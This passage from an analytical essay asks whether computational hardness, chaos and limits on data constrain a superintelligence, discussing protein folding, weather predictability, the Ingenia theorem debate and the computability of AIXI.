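The case for ETH rested on experience. Over several decades, researchers reduced the base for 3-SAT from 2 to about 1.307 without finding a subexponential method, and many concluded that the base could not go below some number greater than 1. If the refutations hold, that limit applied only to the methods people had tried, and two companies' models got below it on the same day. Anyone who argues from expert belief that a superintelligence could not solve some problem faster is relying on the same kind of evidence. However, nobody can yet use the refutations to solve a formula sooner, so little may change in practice when such a belief turns out to be wrong.

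A proved lower bound is more secure. If the 9/4 theorem is correct, no system, however intelligent, can design an arithmetic circuit that multiplies all n × n matrices exactly with fewer than n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions. But the theorem applies only to that task. A system might need only an approximate product, or its matrices might consist mostly of zeros, which it can skip. Haken's theorem is also limited in scope. It applies to every solver that reasons by resolution, including one written by a superintelligence, but a child can see by counting that 20 holes are too few for 21 pigeons to have one each.

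## Protein folding: what worst-case hardness implies for AI

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that usually folds into a specific shape soon after a cell makes it. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists have long wanted to compute it from the protein's amino acid sequence. A simplified version of this problem is NP-hard, yet AI systems now predict the shapes of most natural proteins well. That makes protein folding a good test of the argument that computational hardness limits what a superintelligence could do.

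### Levinthal's count

Around 1960, Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme with chemicals and found that it refolded by itself once he removed them. He concluded that a protein's natural shape is normally the one with the lowest free energy. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find this shape by trying every possible shape. In a common version of his count, each of 100 amino acids can take three local arrangements, which gives 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. At 10^13 shapes a second, trying them all would take more than 10^27 years. Real proteins of this size fold in microseconds to minutes.

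Levinthal himself concluded that proteins don't search at random. A lock with 100 dials, each with three positions, may take 3^100 tries to open if it gives no sign until every dial is right. If each dial clicks when it is right, 300 tries are enough. The forces between amino acids work a little like the clicks. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated that a small energy penalty for each wrong local arrangement would shorten the search to a realistic time. So Levinthal's huge number doesn't by itself make folding a hard problem.

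### Folding on a grid

The evidence for hardness comes from a model that Ken Dill introduced in 1985. It has only two kinds of amino acid, H (which avoids water) and P (which doesn't). A fold places the chain on a grid, with one amino acid per point and neighbours in the chain on adjacent points. Its score is the number of pairs of H's that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain. A chain of four H's scores 0 in a straight line and 1 when bent into a U, because the two ends are then adjacent. The best fold has the highest score, which represents the lowest energy. A chain of 100 amino acids has roughly 10^67 possible folds on a three-dimensional grid.

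In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on this grid is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid. Berger and Leighton's proof uses bin packing, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether items of various sizes fit into a given number of boxes. The proof converts any packing puzzle into a chain whose H's can form a perfect cube only if the items fit. A fast method for folding every chain would therefore solve every packing puzzle.

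In 1995, William Hart and Sorin Istrail showed that a fast method can still find a fold with at least about three-eighths of the best possible score. That guarantee is no use to a biologist, because a fold that misses most of the contacts may look nothing like the right one.

### AlphaFold 2 and its successors

In the CASP competition, held every two years, research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The usual score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.5 ångströms across.) If the four percentages are 80, 92, 98 and 100, the score is 92.5. Structural biologists informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

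In the 2020 round, CASP14, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Its median was 87 on the hardest proteins, those with no known structure to use as a template. The best median for such proteins two years earlier was just under 60.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape with a neural network trained on about 170,000 measured structures, instead of searching for the shape with the lowest energy. For each new protein, it also uses related sequences from other species as clues to the shape. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only when a matching mutation occurs in the other, so pairs that change together across species are probably close together in the fold. For a chain of 384 amino acids, one run of the network takes about a minute on a single graphics chip.

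AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. After CASP16, held the same year, the assessors judged structure prediction nearly solved for single protein domains (compact units that fold on their own). Predicting the structures of RNA and of antibodies bound to their targets remained much harder. Some proteins switch between two stable folds. When Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues tested AlphaFold on seven of these that were not in its training data, it found both folds for only one. Newer systems have begun to address this weakness. Microsoft's BioEmu, released in 2025, generates thousands of the shapes a protein moves between. Predicting a protein's final shape is also a different task from working out how the chain folds into it.

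### Why this contradicts no theorem

Berger and Leighton's theorem applies to methods that must find the best fold for every chain, including chains that encode packing puzzles. Natural proteins are a small and unusual subset of these chains. A protein that folded too slowly, or often got stuck in the wrong shape, would have harmed the organism that made it, so evolution has removed most such chains. Aaronson pointed out in 2005 that a protein designed to encode a hard puzzle would probably get stuck too. It would then have no reliable natural shape to predict.

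Evolution's trial and error also left data. AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, which suggests that it relies heavily on this data. In *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough*, Jutla and Sharma (2026) argue more generally that deduction takes so much computation in the worst case that mathematicians have to borrow patterns from nature, and that this justifies the enormous size of language models. Protein prediction fits their account well. But they also reason from worst cases, so their conclusion that such borrowing is necessary is too strong.

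The predictions are also approximate. A score of 92 leaves some atoms out of place, and AlphaFold 2 doesn't prove that no better fold exists. Finally, NP-hardness describes how the work grows as chains get longer without limit, while most proteins have fewer than 1,000 amino acids.

### The argument from hardness to weak AI

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gives six arguments against a "singularity", in which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence grows exponentially. In the argument from computational hardness, he points out that even exponential growth in performance can't keep up if the computation a problem requires grows faster than exponentially, and that no amount of growth makes an undecidable problem decidable. He concedes that most hardness results are about worst cases and that AI relies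 on heuristics, which usually work but carry no guarantee. But he adds that heuristics have limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence won't be able to solve some classes of problem "even approximately". AlphaFold 2 doesn't refute Walsh, because he was arguing against runaway growth and expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

Others have drawn stronger conclusions. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay from an investment firm, argues that hard problems will limit a superintelligence much as they limit people. The writer Ramez Naam argued that making a mind more intelligent may be exponentially difficult, and he gave some cases of protein folding as examples of problems with that difficulty.

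In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen replies that such an argument fails unless four premises all hold. The tasks that matter must be hard in the sense of the theorems, which usually means that they require exact answers on worst-case inputs. The best agent must be able to handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving those larger problems must bring only slightly larger rewards, and small rewards must not compound.

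The first premise is false for natural proteins, as shown above, and for many practical versions of the travelling salesman problem, the first hard problem on Pebblebed's list. Gwern notes that people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest.

The second premise leaves out constant factors, as complexity theory does, but better code, special chips and more machines can make one agent thousands of times faster than another. Such a speed-up lets an agent solve much larger problems when the work grows polynomially with problem size, but only slightly larger ones when it grows exponentially. In the exponential case, the premise is therefore close to true and Gwern's objection is weak.

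The premise about rewards is doubtful because a gain in accuracy can matter more or less than its size suggests. On the hardest proteins, a moderate gain, from a score of 60 to 87, turned rough predictions into structures that biologists could use. Elsewhere the last few per cent may have no practical value. Advantages can also compound over repeated games, so a chess program that wins 94 per cent of its games will win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

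Naam's calculation assumes that the effort needed to design a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 per cent of the AI's own level. Gwern answers that the AI could copy itself and could use more computing power for each improvement. Both replies are right, but self-improvement could still be slow if each step takes much more effort than the last.

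Gwern's reply refutes the general argument but doesn't show that any particular hard task is feasible. Whether hardness limits a superintelligence at some task depends on the inputs it would actually face and how good its answer needs to be.

### Simulating electrons

The argument is stronger for the quantum physics of matter. To predict a material's properties from first principles, a program has to solve the Schrödinger equation for all its electrons together. If it divides space into a coarse grid of ten points in each direction, each electron has 2,000 options, counting its two possible spins. No two electrons can share an option and all electrons are alike, so a state of the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt has an amplitude for each way of choosing 28 options out of 2,000. Storing the state would therefore take about 7 × 10^62 numbers, whereas Lloyd's ultimate laptop could store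 about 10^31 bits.

Physicists avoid this by giving up exactness. Density functional theory, which Walter Kohn and colleagues developed in the 1960s, replaces the joint state of all the electrons with their density at each point in space, so the work typically grows only as the cube of the number of electrons. The theory would be exact if anyone knew one term in its equations, but people have to approximate that term. The simplest approximation gives silicon a band gap (the energy needed to free an electron to carry current) of about half the measured value. One common method is more accurate, but the work grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons, and the results can still be off by several per cent.

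AI can improve the approximation where it has good data to learn from. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a neural network called Skala to supply the missing term, and its energies for small molecules were nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements. Nobody knows how far this will extend to larger and stranger materials.

A quantum computer could store the state of those 28 electrons in 2,000 quantum bits, one for each option, and follow its changes over time without needing exponentially many steps. Finding the lowest-energy state is harder. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that a fast method for computing Kohn's missing term exactly would give a fast method for every problem in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. Most researchers think even quantum computers can't solve all of those problems quickly. But this is another worst-case result. In 2023 Seunghoon Lee and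 colleagues looked for molecules on which ordinary approximate methods need exponentially growing time, and found no evidence that such cases are common in chemistry. A superintelligence probably couldn't simulate an arbitrary piece of matter exactly, but it could predict many useful properties well.

### Problems that are hard to approximate

Walsh's claim that some problems are hard to solve even approximately is correct if P ≠ NP. The travelling salesman problem is an example with a short proof. It is NP-hard to decide whether a network of n points has a round trip that visits each point once and uses only the network's links. This becomes a travelling salesman problem if each link has length 1 and each missing link has length 1,000n. If the round trip exists, the shortest route has length n. If not, every route uses a missing link and is longer than 1,000n. A fast program that always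 found a route at most 1,000 times the shortest could therefore be used to decide whether the round trip exists. The same proof works for any number in place of 1,000.

Those distances could not occur on a map, where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For distances that obey this rule, Nicos Christofides found a fast method in 1976 that always produces a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest one.

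3-SAT is hard even to approximate. If every clause has three different variables, a random assignment makes each clause false with probability 1/8, so on average it satisfies seven-eighths of them. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once. If P ≠ NP, no superintelligence on ordinary hardware could have a polynomial-time method that guarantees such an improvement. It could still do better on many formulas, as SAT solvers already do.

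The argument from hardness works best when someone chooses the inputs to be hard. Cryptographers do this, and they want typical keys to be as hard to break as the worst ones. Proteins were under no selection pressure to be hard to predict.

### A claimed proof about human-like AI

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that learning to behave like a person from examples of human behaviour is computationally intractable. They call this the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who has perfect data and can use any present or future learning method.

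Each data point pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of bits. Dr Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, whose probability of picking a human-like behaviour exceeds chance by at least 1/n^d, where n is the length of the situation in bits and d is a constant. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, an advantage of one in a million is enough. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible in the same sense.

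The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Its data are pairs of an n-bit string and a single bit. Either some short, fast program predicts the bit perfectly from the string, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. According to a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara, telling these two cases apart is intractable.

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method.
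2. Give it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the bits as behaviours.
3. Run it several times, test each program it produces on fresh samples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect predictor exists, and if not, none does.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so the fast learning method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades or so is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece can't help, since a fast way to build and join the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole.

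### The objection and the later exchange

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in the second step. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. The proof needs a learner that works on any data a fast program could generate, including data scrambled by a cryptographic function. Theorists have known since the 1980s that no efficient learner can do this if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

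To show that the argument is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with labels for photographs. The mathematics is unchanged, so the same argument would "prove" that no program can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, though programs have done this since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. One could also call amino acid sequences "situations" and protein shapes "behaviours", and conclude that AlphaFold 2 is impossible. As with Berger and Leighton's chains, the theorem is about a large class of inputs, and nobody has shown that the inputs of interest are among the hard ones.

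Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only data that a fast program can generate. This restriction is natural if human thought is itself feasible computation, but it still admits far more than human behaviour. Another possible defence is that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easier if the data include the written working. Without it, the task may become pointless, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms or mostly familiar ones, whose code may already be in the training data.

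These replies leave open whether learning human behaviour is feasible, as Guerzhoy acknowledges. But a repaired theorem would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and nobody has one. It would also apply only to systems that imitate people. AlphaFold 2 doesn't, and a superintelligence could outperform people without resembling them.

Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Physical processes on Earth produced beings that use language. If producing such beings is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is less convincing than the original objection, because there is a third possibility. Intractability describes how the required resources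 grow as cases get larger, but evolution had to succeed only once, with a whole planet and billions of years available. Evolution also didn't have to match a given set of behaviours, whereas Dr Ingenia does.

Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their view. In a 2026 article for psychologists, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, they cite their earlier paper for the claim that AI systems are decoys, and warn against using them in place of human subjects. In Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*, van Rooij says that researchers can't rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code". Their warning doesn't depend on the theorem, because a program could predict people's answers in an experiment without showing how they think, just as AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final structure without showing how it folds.

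## Weather forecasting: limits of information and of physical experiment

AlphaFold 2 could learn to predict protein shapes because laboratories had measured many of them and the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins contained clues to the rest. Nobody has comparable data for predicting whether it will rain in Paris a month from today. That depends on details of today's atmosphere that no instrument has recorded, and more computing power can't make up for those missing measurements.

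### Errors that double

One simple rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten at each step and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.7316, it gives 0.316, then 0.16, then 0.6. The rule involves no chance and takes very little computation. But if you know the starting value to only four decimal places, you know nothing about the value after four steps, because it depends entirely on the fifth and later digits. Each extra digit of measurement lets you predict one more step.

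Weather shows sensitive dependence on initial conditions, meaning that small differences in its starting state can grow into large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this in 1961, when he restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that showed 0.506 where the machine had stored 0.506127. The difference between the two runs doubled about every four simulated days, and by the second month they no longer resembled each other. Lorenz (1975) later explained that if observations can't show which of several similar states is the true one, forecasters have no basis for choosing among the different futures that follow from them.

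The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast small errors grow on average. An initial error ε becomes roughly ε × e^(λt) after a time t. If a forecast is useless once its error reaches δ, it lasts for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives this formula with an extra constant. If small forecast errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day, and measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by (ln 10)/λ, or 6.6 days. A thousandfold improvement extends it by only about 20 days.

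The formula doesn't include computing power. Faster computers help real forecasters because their models of the atmosphere are imperfect, but even a superintelligence with a perfect model would need measurements ten times as accurate to forecast each extra week. The formula applies only to the exact state of the weather at a given time. Averages can be predictable much further ahead. For example, anyone can predict that next July in Paris will be warmer than next January.

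### Why better measurements may stop helping

According to this formula, a forecast can last as long as you like if you measure accurately enough. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger scales. In his model, motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

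Seminar slides from ECMWF (2017), the European weather centre, explain the cap with a short calculation. The time an error takes to spread to motions twice as large shrinks at smaller scales, at a rate that depends on how the wind's energy is divided among scales. If the energy falls off as k^(-5/3), where k is the number of waves per unit of distance, the time is proportional to k^(-2/3), so each halving of size multiplies it by about 0.63.

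Suppose an error takes five days to spread through the last step, up to the largest patterns, and 3.1, 2.0, 1.25 and 0.8 days to spread through the four steps before it. An error that starts five steps down then needs about 12.2 days to reach the top. Even if the steps continued downward for ever, the total would be only 13.5 days. Perfect knowledge of everything except the smallest eddies would therefore add at most 1.3 days. Halving the distance between sensors in every direction requires eight times as many sensors, and each halving gains less time than the one before.

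In real air, friction smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the steps end there. Below that size the Lyapunov formula applies again, but errors grow so fast that a tenfold better measurement would extend the forecast by only a few seconds.

The limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted depends on how energy is distributed across scales. If energy falls off as k^(-3), where k is the wavenumber, errors take equally long to spread from each scale to the next larger one, and the total time has no limit. The atmosphere's spectrum is close to k^(-3) at scales above several hundred kilometres and close to k^(-5/3) below them, so the argument for a limit relies on the smaller scales. The main objection to Lorenz's model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion*, is that it combines equations for two-dimensional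 flow with a k^(-5/3) spectrum.

The familiar two-week figure is older than this argument and goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early atmospheric model in which errors doubled every five days. More recent simulations put the limit at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics. Current forecasts fall short of these limits, and not always because of tiny eddies. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the largest starting errors in simulations of two winter storms were at the longest wavelengths, where better observations could still help.

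### Thirty-day forecasts in hindsight

Since about 2022, neural networks have matched or beaten the best physics-based models on many measures of forecast accuracy. They learn from about 40 years of "reanalysis", a reconstruction of past weather from observations. Forecasters usually judge skill by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal, and treat a forecast as useful while the correlation is above 0.6. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network for research. By this measure, its forecasts were useful for 9.1 days, and those of Huawei's Pangu-Weather for 9.3. The best operational forecasts remain useful for roughly ten days.

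This success is a reason to be cautious about claimed limits. Neural networks needed only 40 years of records, whereas an earlier estimate was that forecasting from past data alone would require some 10^30 years of them. That estimate was for a forecaster who looks for a past day almost identical to today and sees what followed. Neural networks instead learn general rules for how weather changes.

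Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, to produce forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, calculated how changing each starting value would reduce the error, and adjusted the values slightly. They repeated this many times, beginning with a two-day forecast and extending it in steps to 14 days, or to 32 days for 61 of the starting times.

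The adjusted starting states cut the ten-day forecast error by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. The 32-day versions remained useful for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in the starting data, so on that evidence any of these states could have been the true one.

The procedure can't produce a real forecast because it requires data on the future weather. Vonich and Hakim present it as proof that starting states with such long-lasting skill exist. They infer that the atmosphere is probably predictable for at least that long at large scales, and that fast-growing small errors may have little effect on the large patterns.

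Vonich and Hakim's result has another possible explanation. Small errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so in 30 days a small change grows about a billionfold, unless it reaches its maximum size first. Someone who knows the outcome can therefore steer the model towards it with tiny changes to the starting state. Vonich and Hakim found that longer forecasts needed increasingly fine adjustments, and they switched to higher-precision arithmetic to make them. This is consistent with steering, though a search for the true starting state would need fine adjustments too.

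Tests with another model suggest that the adjustments partly steered GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Some of the difference may come from converting the data, since Pangu-Weather uses a finer grid and fewer inputs. But if the adjustments had only corrected mistakes in the starting data, they should have reduced the two models' errors by more similar amounts.

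In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast instead. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for adjusting the starting state. The size of the improvement therefore doesn't show whether the starting data or the model was at fault. When they allowed only changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, adjusting the starting state alone reduced GraphCast's error by just 31 per cent. They now say they are less certain how to interpret the 30-day result, and ask where meaningful tracking of the weather ends and overfitting begins.

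### The missing butterfly effect

Another objection is that small errors may grow too slowly in AI models. In physics-based models, the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, as expected from Lorenz's 1969 argument. In the standard AI models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested, small errors grew at the same moderate rate as large ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four models that generate many possible forecasts instead of one.

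Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a simple system of equations with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. When a network was trained on all the variables at every time step, its errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the real equations, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

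Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. It consists of four separate networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasts from the 24-hour network stay useful for 9.3 days and show no butterfly effect. Small errors do grow rapidly in the 1-hour network, but its forecasts stay useful for only 2 days. Apparently a network forecasts better when it learns the average effect of small motions without tracking them.

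So leaving out the butterfly effect can improve a ten-day forecast, but it also makes these models poor evidence about the ultimate limit on forecasting, because they largely lack the process that Lorenz thought would set it. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts tracked the real weather and not just another run of the model. But they chose the starting states using knowledge of the weather that followed, which weakens their reply. Nobody has yet shown that measurements available on the starting day could support a 30-day forecast of this kind.

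### Experiments that take time

Other sciences also need information from outside the computer, and some of it takes time to collect. A mouse lives for two or three years, so directly testing whether a drug lengthens its life takes about that long. A simulation could replace the test only if someone already understood ageing in mice well enough to simulate it accurately, because simulating the animal's electrons exactly is infeasible.

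A more intelligent researcher can reduce the amount of data needed, but mostly by choosing better experiments. A standard trial comparing a drug with a placebo needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. Testing a weak drug with d = 0.2 takes about 400 patients per group, while testing a strong one with d = 0.8 takes about 25. A superintelligence might shorten trials a great deal by designing stronger drugs. But it couldn't be as certain about the weak drug with 25 patients per group as with 400, however well it analyzed the results, unless it had other evidence.

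Sometimes the available data don't determine the answer. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives the example of particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too little accelerator data to choose between them. A superintelligence might help most by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The Large Hadron Collider took about ten years to build, and even a perfect design would have needed a tunnel, thousands of magnets and a lot of electricity.

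Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. Genewein and colleagues list six limits on a superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*. The table pairs them where they roughly correspond.

| Source of the limit | Genewein and colleagues | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of nature | fundamental physics | physical laws |
| Pace of events | real time | speed of the outside world |
| Moving and shaping matter | physical manipulation | partly under the two factors above |
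| Missing data | ignorance, observability and controllability | need for data |
| Chaos | partly under real time and ignorance | intrinsic complexity |
| Mathematics | complexity theory; logic | not listed |
| Laws, habits and consent | not listed | constraints from humans |

Neither list shows how much any of these limits will matter for a particular goal. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their list doesn't easily show whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of the obstacles over time, such as by running experiments faster or with fewer steps. He suggests that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Some readers think even this underestimates how many bottlenecks a superintelligence could avoid.

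Chaos is the clearest case in which more intelligence would add little. Amodei expects even a very powerful AI to predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers do now. For most experiments, nobody knows how much of the time they now take is unavoidable. A blood test that predicts lifespan after a month might replace a two-year test in mice, but researchers would first have to check its predictions against mice that had lived out their lives.

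### How much can three frames reveal?

People also disagree about how much a superintelligence could learn from very little data. In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the stars flicker in a pattern that encodes an image, and another image follows years later. Humanity turns out to live inside a simulation run by much slower beings, so people have years to think between images and work out a great deal about the physics of the outside world. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though he doesn't claim that it would prefer the theory to Newton's.

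The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that many different laws fit the same frames. Three positions of an apple are consistent with a constant downward push, a pull that weakens with distance, and endless other, stranger rules. The frames also don't show whether the apple is eight centimetres or eight kilometres wide.

The serious candidates also differ by far too little to see. An apple falls about 1.2 metres in half a second. Newton's gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple nears the Earth's centre, but this moves the apple less than a tenth of a micrometre further than a constant pull would, which is under a ten-thousandth of a pixel if each pixel covers a millimetre. Einstein's correction to Newton is smaller still, at around one part in a billion near the Earth's surface.

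This does not refute Yudkowsky's literal claim, because a mind can think of a theory without evidence that favours it. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it. But to rely on general relativity, a superintelligence would need observations for which its predictions differ from those of Newton's theory. One is a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which differs from the Newtonian prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in 1859, using observations that went back to 1697. A superintelligence could have recognised the importance of these observations much sooner than people did, but it could not have got the same evidence from pictures of an apple.

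As titotal admits, an AI with internet access could look up the known laws of physics. Facts about particular people and objects are often harder to get. Suppose a password is the name of its owner's first cat, and the name appears in no record the AI can reach. The AI could rank common cat names and try them in order, but a week of conversation about other subjects would barely improve the ranking.

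## AIXI: an ideal agent defined with unlimited computation

Three frames of a falling apple are consistent with Newton's law, Einstein's theory and infinitely many stranger rules. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a formula for how much weight to give each rule that fits the data. Marcus Hutter built on it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which introduced AIXI in 2000. AIXI is an agent that, by one precise standard, makes the best possible use of its data, given unlimited computation.

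### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program whose output begins with the data so far gets a weight of 2^-l, where l is its length in bits. This is the probability of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. All other programs get a weight of zero.

Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs fit. One prints 01 over and over and is 10 bits long. The other prints 0101 and then only 1s, and is 14 bits long. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, a ratio of 16 to 1. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives the probability of a next symbol as the total weight of the programs that fit the data plus that symbol, divided by the total weight of the programs that fit the data. Here, the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 16/17, or about 94 per cent. If the next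 symbol is 1, the first program no longer fits and the second has all the remaining weight.

The full method does this with all programs, and it learns quickly. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) give a proof that its squared errors sum to at most K ln 2 on average over all time, where K is the length of the shortest program for the true source. If K is 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693. The method can then misjudge the chance of the next bit by 10 percentage points or more at most about 69,000 times on average, however long the data continue.

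No program can compute these probabilities exactly, because deciding whether a program that has printed 010 will ever print the next 1 is a form of the halting problem. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and the total weight it finds will rise towards the true value, but it can't compute how much is still missing.

### The AIXI formula

AIXI acts in cycles. In each one it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. In cycle k of a life of m cycles, it chooses

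aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- Each q is a program for a possible world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum covers every q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly the past observations and rewards followed by one imagined future.
- The square brackets hold the total reward in that future.
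- Each of the other sums averages over what the world might do next, and each "max" picks the best action at that point, given everything the agent would have seen by then.
- "Arg max" means that the result is the best action itself and not its value.

AIXI explores when it expects the information gained to increase its total reward. For example, suppose that two programs fit the past and the first is two bits shorter, so their probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. The left button gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right button gives nothing under the first and 3 under the second. With one cycle left, AIXI presses left, because right gives only 0.6 on average. With ten cycles left, pressing left every time gives 10. Trying right once and then using the better button gives 9 under the first program and 30 under the second, or 13.2 on average, so AIXI tries right first.

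By definition, no agent has a higher weighted average of expected reward across all computable worlds than AIXI. Shane Legg and Hutter used this average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI has the highest possible score.

### How far beyond computable

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use an argument much like the one about the halting problem to prove that AIXI is uncomputable. If AIXI were computable, a program could contain a copy of it. That program could run a world that gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the copy would do, and 1 in every cycle after the agent first does something different. Because the program has a finite length, it has a weight w greater than zero.

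In this world AIXI would keep matching its copy, receive 0 each time and learn to expect 0 for continuing. But nothing in its experience would contradict the program, so the expected reward for doing something else would be at least w. Once the expected reward for continuing fell below w, AIXI would have to do something else. It would then no longer match its copy, which is a contradiction.

Limit computability is a weaker property. A problem is limit computable if a program can give a provisional answer, revise it as it runs and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. The halting problem is limit computable because a program can answer "never stops" at first and change its answer if the program in question stops. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable to guide practical research.

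AIXI with an infinite future, as Hutter first defined it, fails this test for two reasons. If two actions are equally good, a program that compares ever better estimates of their values may switch between them forever. The definition also counts only rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues without further reward. AIXI takes the second. To choose this way in general, it has to determine which worlds end, so the halting problem arises again.

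Both difficulties can be remedied by having the agent count all rewards and accept any action whose value is within some small ε of the best. This version is limit computable, so a halting oracle would be enough to run it, whereas the original may need an oracle two levels stronger. But it still isn't computable, so an ordinary machine running it could always change its answer later.

### The choice of universal machine

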